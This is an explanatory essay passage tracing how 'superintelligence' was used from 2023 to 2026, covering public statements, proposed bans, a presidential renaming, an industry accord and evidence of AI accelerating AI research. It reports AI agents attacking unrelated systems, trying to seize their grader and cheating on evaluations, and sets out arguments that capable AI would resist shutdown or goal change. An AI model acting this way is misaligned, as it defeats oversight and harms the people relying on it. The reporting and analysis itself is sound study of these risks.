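| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "personal superintelligence" | An assistant for every user |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | A ban on AI that outdoes all humans at nearly all mental work |
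| November 2025 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | "humanist superintelligence" | Powerful AI for particular problems, within limits |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "foothills of the singularity" | The singularity is near |
| Summer 2026 | Elon Musk, then Altman | The singularity has arrived (paraphrase) | AI now improves faster than people can follow |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | "self-improving superintelligence" | Something that could kill everyone within the decade |
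| 26 September 2026 | China's foreign ministry | "respects the US side's wording" | Courtesy, without adopting the American term |
| 29 September 2026 | Donald Trump | "Super Intelligence", "SI" | Everything that US law calls artificial intelligence |
| 22 November 2026 | Alexandr Wang, Meta | "Superintelligence is arriving" | Machines will soon outdo the best humans in nearly every field |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Unclear, since by then the term had two meanings |

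### The public statements of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, in mid-March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, Tallinn, Hogarth, Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace humans. The institute suggested judging a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it.

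The laboratories carried on despite the letter's call for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI, objected that the signatories were promoting a science-fiction scenario and neglecting those harms. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance" about what to pause, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Bill Gates declined to sign because he didn't think a pause by one group would solve anything.

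Two months later, on 22 May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, published a short post called "Governance of superintelligence". They treated superintelligence as more powerful than AGI and proposed an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. It described reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks.

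Company heads understandably found the second text easier to sign. The organizers of the pause letter had asked for a particular action, with a time limit and a threshold that OpenAI had just reached. The May sentence described a danger and left the remedy open, so people who wanted AI banned and people who wanted to build it could both agree with it. The result was an impressive list of signatories, but their signatures show only that they were willing to call extinction a serious possibility, not what they would give up to avoid it.

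In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had helped create the first popular web browser, rejected these worries in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. He called AI a "Philosopher's Stone" and said humanity was "poised for an intelligence takeoff". AI would prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and war, he argued, so any slowdown would cost lives, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered hostile to progress, along with "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

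Andreessen is a self-described accelerationist, but his takeoff is not quite Good's intelligence explosion. He expected it to expand human abilities, with people still in charge, and he said little about a machine with goals of its own. Anyone who pictures AI this way will find talk of extinction absurd, because the picture includes nothing that could cause it, deliberately or by accident. Vinge and Bostrom had asked whether people would stay in charge during a takeoff, and Andreessen mostly assumed that they would.

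### The word becomes a goal and a brand

In June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. It was the first well-known company named after the idea. In their announcement, they wrote that superintelligence was "within reach" and that they would have "one goal and one product", without being distracted by selling anything in the meantime. Investors reportedly valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, when it still had no product.

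Altman adopted the word gradually. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would be between 2030 and 2035 if "a few" means two to four. In his January 2025 post "Reflections", he said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that". In "The Gentle Singularity", published that June, he called OpenAI, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". He also wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," using the astronomers' term for the boundary of a black hole.

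Reporters tended to make such remarks sound more definite. Jackson (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’* that OpenAI had announced in January that superintelligence was its primary goal for the year. Altman had written only that the company was starting to turn towards it, and had set no deadline.

Hassabis had once doubted Zuckerberg's interest in AI, but Zuckerberg now caught up quickly. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which labels data for training AI systems, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. At the end of the month Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang in charge. In a memo to staff, according to Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence*, he promised "a new era for humanity" and said he would do what it took for Meta to lead the way. Meta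 was reportedly offering researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

The same article defines superintelligence as systems that do tasks "as well as or better than humans". This is closer to AGI, since a machine that only matched humans would qualify. Readers who first met the word in business news that summer therefore learned a weaker meaning.

Zuckerberg then changed the idea in a public letter on 30 July, predicting that everyone would have "a personal superintelligence that helps you achieve your goals". It would also help its owner have adventures and "be a better friend". He contrasted this with unnamed rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He expected people to use their superintelligence mainly through smart glasses, which Meta sells. Jackson notes that the letter mentions safety only briefly,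 with a promise to be "rigorous" about new risks and careful about which models to release openly.

In Zuckerberg's version, every customer would have a superintelligence, whereas in Bostrom's scenario one project takes control. Zuckerberg didn't explain why a machine far cleverer than its owner in every field would keep following the owner's instructions, or what would happen when two people's superintelligences pursued opposite goals. His letter reads most naturally as a description of a very good assistant. If the machine is only somewhat cleverer than current assistants, those questions hardly arise, but then it isn't a superintelligence in the older sense.

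### A proposed ban and a narrower definition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized another statement, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories noted that leading companies had declared superintelligence their goal, and described it as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in".

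Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did many people with no connection to computer science, including Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 others added their names. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, did not sign this one.

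The organizers had learned from the pause letter. In 2023 they had tried to stop work on the next model, which gave anyone who wanted better chatbots or medical software a reason to object. In 2025 they left current products alone and targeted a machine that did not exist. That made the statement easier to support but harder to apply. A laboratory trains a model somewhat better than its last one and learns afterwards what it can do. A government enforcing the ban would therefore need something like the computing threshold of 2023 to decide in advance which training runs were too risky.

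Two weeks later Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and now ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, announced his own superintelligence team. He called its aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works "in service of" people. He wanted systems that "tend towards the domain specific", such as one for medical diagnosis, rather than an unlimited and highly autonomous entity.

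A system that diagnosed illness better than any doctor but could do little else would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Suleyman kept the name but was in effect proposing to build something narrower. That may be a sensible safety measure, because a machine confined to medicine has fewer ways to escape control than one that can do anything. Suleyman's limits remove some of what frightened people about superintelligence, whereas Zuckerberg had made it sound friendly by proposing to give everybody one.

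### "The singularity has arrived"

In 2026 several of the same men began making claims about the present as well as the future. Hassabis said in May that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Musk announced on his social network, X, that it had arrived, and Altman agreed a few weeks later, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Hassabis's claim is the weakest of the three, since it allows that the singularity could still be a long way off.

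The claim means different things depending on which of the older ideas the executives had in mind. If they meant Good's runaway process, it requires AI systems that keep redesigning their successors without much human help. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, accepts that a "gentler singularity" may be under way but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle. If they meant only Kurzweil's rising curve, they were claiming that progress has become very fast, which people can say in almost any year. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that none of the executives had defined the term, and he accused Altman of "aping Elon".

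Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, called talk of the singularity "made up". Bostrom was more cautious. Like Altman, he compared the singularity to a black hole, but his point was that someone who falls past the event horizon can never come back, yet notices nothing at the time. People, Altman included, therefore could not know whether they had passed the point of no return. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but thought they still lacked the ability to keep learning on the job. He said working with one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day".

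Marcus's practical test was whether people could still turn the machines off. He said they could if they wanted to, but that they don't, "mainly because of greed". This weakens his reassurance because, as Good had warned, being able to turn machines off is of little use if people are paid to leave them on.

The public had also become more receptive that summer because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney saw the episode as a gross failure of security at OpenAI, not an emerging superintelligence. They also denied that humans and machines are climbing a "single ladder" of intelligence, because AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can manage. Even if both points are right,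 an agent can do damage with the skills it has without being generally smarter than people.

### A resignation and an alarm

In early September a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10%. On 9 September a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about that figure, and he called it "not unreasonable".

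An essay in Prospect asks why this caused such a stir. Coxon was a junior employee, and Bostrom had published the main argument in a bestseller twelve years earlier. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had put it in the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay suggests that Coxon's post was a final straw for people already uneasy about AI, and complains that journalists assumed the builders must know best. The linguist Emily Bender, a long-standing critic of the industry, lamented "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage. (She and others also hold that the talk of extinction distracts from present harms, a dispute with its own evidence.)

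Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, but working inside the company gave him much less authority on whether they were right. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases of superintelligence, because there haven't been any. Hinton's remark adds little independent support, since he had already put the danger at 10 to 20%.

Politicians acted on the warnings within weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports the proposal alongside calls from both industry and government to pause the most advanced work.

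The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* summarizes the House bill. The bill would first bar anyone from training or modifying an advanced system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. It defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, by then three and a half years old, at about twice that, so the pause would cover most leading models. The bill would then ban superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations.

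Casar and his co-sponsors defined what they were banning as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The first half is easier to satisfy than Bostrom's definition, because any margin over humans is enough. The second half requires no particular level of intelligence, so a fairly stupid system with control of enough weapons would qualify. This is probably reasonable for lawmakers, who are concerned with danger rather than intelligence, but it gives "superintelligence" another new meaning. Neither bill had become law by late November.

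### Trump renames artificial intelligence

During Sanders's effort to ban superintelligence, Trump was trying to rename all AI "super intelligence". He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new term at the UN Security Council the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) told defense readers that Trump was rebranding AI with a term that already meant something else.

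The new term entered diplomacy before it appeared in US government documents. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it.

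China's state news agency, Xinhua, instead described a bilateral AI dialogue, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. When reporters asked about the name, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". The spokesperson then referred to "artificial intelligence technologies", and The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version. Both countries' accounts gave the same practical commitments, including a next round of talks in November, and only the American name suggested that the talks were about superintelligence.

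Trump made the change official on 29 September with an executive order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints in full. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. The order's stated reason is that today's systems go beyond imitating human intelligence and "amplify human ingenuity". The newspaper attributes the change to Trump's wish to repair the technology's poor public image. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump's own reason, that "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest".

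For now, the order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that US law gives "artificial intelligence". As Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, that means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This includes spam filters and the chess program that Bostrom's definition excludes. Trump also told Kratsios to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November, though only Congress could adopt it.

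By itself, the order puts no duties on private companies and carries no penalties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that sets many American technical standards, began changing its wording anyway. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House regarded people who still said "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". After the midterm elections in November he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither he nor the commission gave details. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) points out that compelling companies to use a word might violate the First Amendment.

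### The accord

On the day of the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document on AI safety. Six executives signed with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk and Huang. Each company promised internal controls on what its models can do, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The controls are meant to cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and to stop the companies' own models from breaking into systems by accident.

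The promises cover models that companies were already training and selling, and the signatories left open whether the promises should later become law. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing, so each company can choose who checks its work and how. Arnold & Porter argue that the accord could still have legal consequences, because a company that breaks a public promise can face claims of deceptive practice, and courts may come to treat the four measures as ordinary good conduct, even for firms that never signed.

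The list of signatories doesn't separate believers in superintelligence from sceptics. Huang signed, despite having called talk of the singularity "made up". Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which had a team devoted to "humanist superintelligence", attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump treated the subject as a contest with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing, and he expected there would be no second place. Bostrom had made a similar claim about the first project to pull far ahead, but he saw it as a reason for alarm. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury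 Secretary Scott Bessent among the force's members.

### Wang's warning

On 21 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed that he and the company's model, Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Many mathematicians consider it the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Some news reports immediately treated the problem as settled, but *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) makes clear that mathematicians were still checking the claimed proof two days later.

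Wang, the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did in the next year would greatly affect the world they ended up in.

Wang's argument starts with a surprise from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did extremely well on a mathematics contest for gifted American high-school students. The hardest problems there, he argued, already took more brainpower than most engineers and business people need at work. The models still lacked knowledge of particular fields and the practical ability to get things done, but they acquired a good deal of both over the next two years. Now a model had apparently helped to solve perhaps the hardest problem people have ever set themselves. In his view, AI research is much less demanding than that, so AI should soon be able to do its own research and improve itself. He found it hard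 to imagine people controlling that process if nothing constrained it, or controlling a machine "1000x smarter" than they are.

If the proof fails, the argument loses its most striking evidence. Even if it holds, the argument depends on Wang's assumption that whoever can do the hardest mathematics can do anything easier. That puts all abilities on a single ladder, an idea Riemer and Peter reject. His own account also weakens his case a little, because he says the models had enough intelligence for most jobs in December 2024, yet almost two years later he was still listing "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" as gaps. Those gaps might take much longer to close than the word "plumbing" implies. He did not say what scale would show one mind to be 1,000 times smarter than another.

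Wang then criticized his own industry, writing that it was "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. He said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path". The next day he defended Meta's record in a follow-up post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety and had been a leader on what he called the "SI Accords". He added that Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory to spend most of its computing power on customers rather than on recursive self-improvement.

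Within two days, Wang had used the word in its old sense to warn people and its new abbreviation to reassure them. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, clarified for readers that by "superintelligence" he did not mean Trump's "inane alternative word" for AI. Musk's meaning was less clear. On the day of Wang's warning, he posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and "Welcome to the Singularity", though he had already declared the singularity's arrival in the summer. He had also recently corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, so he may have meant a mind beyond any human's, or he may just have been using the president's word for AI to describe an impressive program.

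Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari, another sponsor of the House bill, responded to Wang's post the same day by repeating their demands for a ban. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein saw no risk that superintelligence was coming and thought the danger lay with the people who control the technology. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of the post but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian called for an immediate stop to training new frontier models and a negotiated agreement with China, and said this would take the decision away from the industry.

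## The adherents' case in their own terms

Builders and alarmists start from the same argument, which has five premises:

1. Human intellect is not a ceiling. Minds much better than ours are possible.
2. People can build machines that reach the human level and pass it.
3. AI that does AI research may speed up its own progress.
4. Capability does not guarantee good aims.
5. Most aims give a capable machine reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

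If all five premises are true, people could end up facing a machine that outthinks them, doesn't care about them and has reasons to stop them from interfering. The premises don't establish how likely that is, because they leave out how well developers can control the aims of what they build. Builders think careful developers can control those aims, and alarmists think nobody can yet. Accelerationists such as Andreessen expect machines to become enormously capable but don't believe the machines will have dangerous aims of their own.

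### Passing the human level

Few people deny that better minds than ours are possible. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asks readers to picture a space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are close together in that space because their brains have almost the same design. Human minds fill one small corner of the space, and there is no obvious reason why the best possible mind should be there.

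The best-known evidence that machines are catching up comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It times people on a large set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and works out how long a task can get before a model fails half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring it to about ten working weeks.

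METR also tried tasks that need judgment, and the models did much worse. When the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training a model to choose a good research question is much harder, because nobody can quickly tell whether it chose well.

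Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested in September that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. Its test results are mixed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently AI learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 99.9% with special supporting software and 62.7% with the standard software.

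In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of long tasks meant to resemble real jobs in 11 fields. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, and every model scored zero in law, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. Safety filters held some models back, so the low scores partly reflect what companies allow their models to do.

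These results support the claim that machines can match or beat people on a growing range of tasks with checkable answers. The claim that they will do so at nearly everything, as superintelligence requires, is still an extrapolation.

### AI that does AI research

Good and Vinge could only imagine machines improving machines, but AI companies now publish figures on it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figures aren't independent evidence.

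OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

A model has about an even chance of finishing a week's work on METR's tests, but an agent inside OpenAI has about an even chance of finishing only a morning's work. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's figure is more realistic. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favor neat tasks that a computer can grade, so forecasters who extend METR's curve expect far too much. Even OpenAI's lower figures are rising quickly, with success on the shorter tasks doubling in seven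 months.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's researchers and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They estimated that since October 2025 the models' scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports their guess that AI's own contribution explained about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, scores would have risen only about a fifth faster than before without AI's contribution.

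The estimate is less certain than "twice as fast" suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 from other ways of doing the analysis. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check.

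Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, a much bigger gain than a doubling of progress. They may have overestimated the gain, or AI may speed up work that isn't the main limit on research.

METR's report alarmed people who were already worried. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, with no human help, less than a year away. The Swedish news site Omni reports in *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* that the forecaster Eli Lifland fears humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

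METR's figures alone don't support dates like these, because research can double in speed and then stay at that speed. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. There is fairly good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research while people direct the work, but the runaway process Good predicted remains a conjecture.

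### Capability without good aims

The fourth premise is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any ultimate goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and goals can be pictured as the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, or at right angles. The thesis is his answer to the natural hope, which the young Yudkowsky shared, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is right and do it.

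Bostrom's thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be very intelligent in this sense and use its skill only to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

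Bostrom's thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume is right, learning moral facts won't by itself change what a machine does. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if anyone who fully grasped morality would want to be good, a machine might be superb at planning yet unable to grasp morality. To refute Bostrom, a critic has to show that skill at planning itself brings good aims, which is harder than showing that moral truths exist.

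In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg's supervisor. AIXI pursues whatever reward its designer specifies, so nothing in its intelligence favors one goal over another. Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power, but Armstrong argues separately that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too.

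Bostrom's argument establishes less than people sometimes claim. It concerns which minds are possible, and he allows exceptions. A very stupid machine might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a machine whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He doesn't show that the machines companies train will have bad aims. A model that learns from vast amounts of human writing might pick up fairly human values. Whether it does, and whether it keeps them as it becomes more capable, are questions about training that philosophy can't answer.

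### Reasons to resist shutdown

The thesis of instrumental convergence starts from the fact that some things are useful for almost any purpose. A machine whose only goal is to calculate pi will produce more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since a machine with a different goal would calculate fewer digits. More computers and better technology for building them would also help. People might get in the way, and their bodies and cities are made of material it could use.

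Bostrom distrusts good behavior that is only a means to some other end. A machine built to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because their help lets it calculate more, and then turn on them once it expects to calculate more without them.

Bostrom attaches several conditions that popular versions of the argument tend to leave out. Acquiring resources takes effort, and a machine with no easy way to get more may do better with what it has. The argument is strongest for a machine with no serious rivals, and he admits that competition between several powerful machines would complicate it in ways nobody fully understands. Even intelligence isn't always worth having. For example, the larva of the sea squirt digests part of its own brain after it has swum to a rock and attached itself permanently.

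The events of 2026 gave adherents something closer to direct evidence. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents also sacrificed copies of themselves so the group could succeed.

That last detail fits Bostrom's account quite well, even though it looks like evidence against a drive for self-preservation. He wrote in 2012 that software that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any one copy, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal. The attempt on the grading program fits too, because a high score is easier to get by controlling the grader than by doing the work.

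In a less dramatic case, models in the GDPx tests broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, according to Tamindir.

But none of this shows a machine seeking resources for a long-term goal of its own. Training rewards models for high scores, and a model that has learned to get them by cheating may be repeating what worked. In Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei blames Anthropic's own, milder incidents partly on broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out. Companies can fix mistakes like that. The incidents make it much harder to say that capable AI will stay within its limits by default, but they are weak evidence that it will try to take over.

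Amodei rejects the strong form of the argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. He also objects that the classic argument has a hidden assumption that AI will focus obsessively on a single narrow goal. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, one commenter replies that this is "a carefully argued conclusion", not an assumption. They disagree about whether very capable systems tend to become single-minded or can stay as muddled and many-sided as people. Builders need such systems to stay many-sided, or at least need to be able to make them so.

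### The builders

Builders believe that somebody will build superintelligence regardless of what they themselves do, so the most careful people should lead. Altman made this argument privately in a 2015 email, before OpenAI existed. Amodei has developed it in the most detail. According to Semafor's summary, he wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

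Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says a careful company can also push its rivals to improve, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

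Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up everyone else. So the builders' strategy reduces the danger only if the benefit of their good example outweighs the harm from the added speed. He believes Anthropic's record shows that it does. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require comparing the world with one in which Anthropic never existed.

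In September 2026, Amodei concluded that care alone was no longer enough. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI was helping to build its successors and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

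He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone else did. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the government would exempt them from antitrust law. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, perhaps including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He compared this to the SALT treaties, which limited Soviet and American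 nuclear missiles.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, also supported the call.

The New Indian Express identifies a flaw in the comparison with SALT. Satellites can count missiles, but a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

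The newspaper also describes a mathematical model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of an AI race between two sides. In one outcome, both sides prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the side behind sprints to catch up. Amodei worries mostly about the sprint, and wants to prevent it by keeping advanced chips from China. In the model, the sprint ends when the side behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and a shortage of chips doesn't have that effect. If the model is right, Amodei should put more effort into persuading Beijing that the danger is real.

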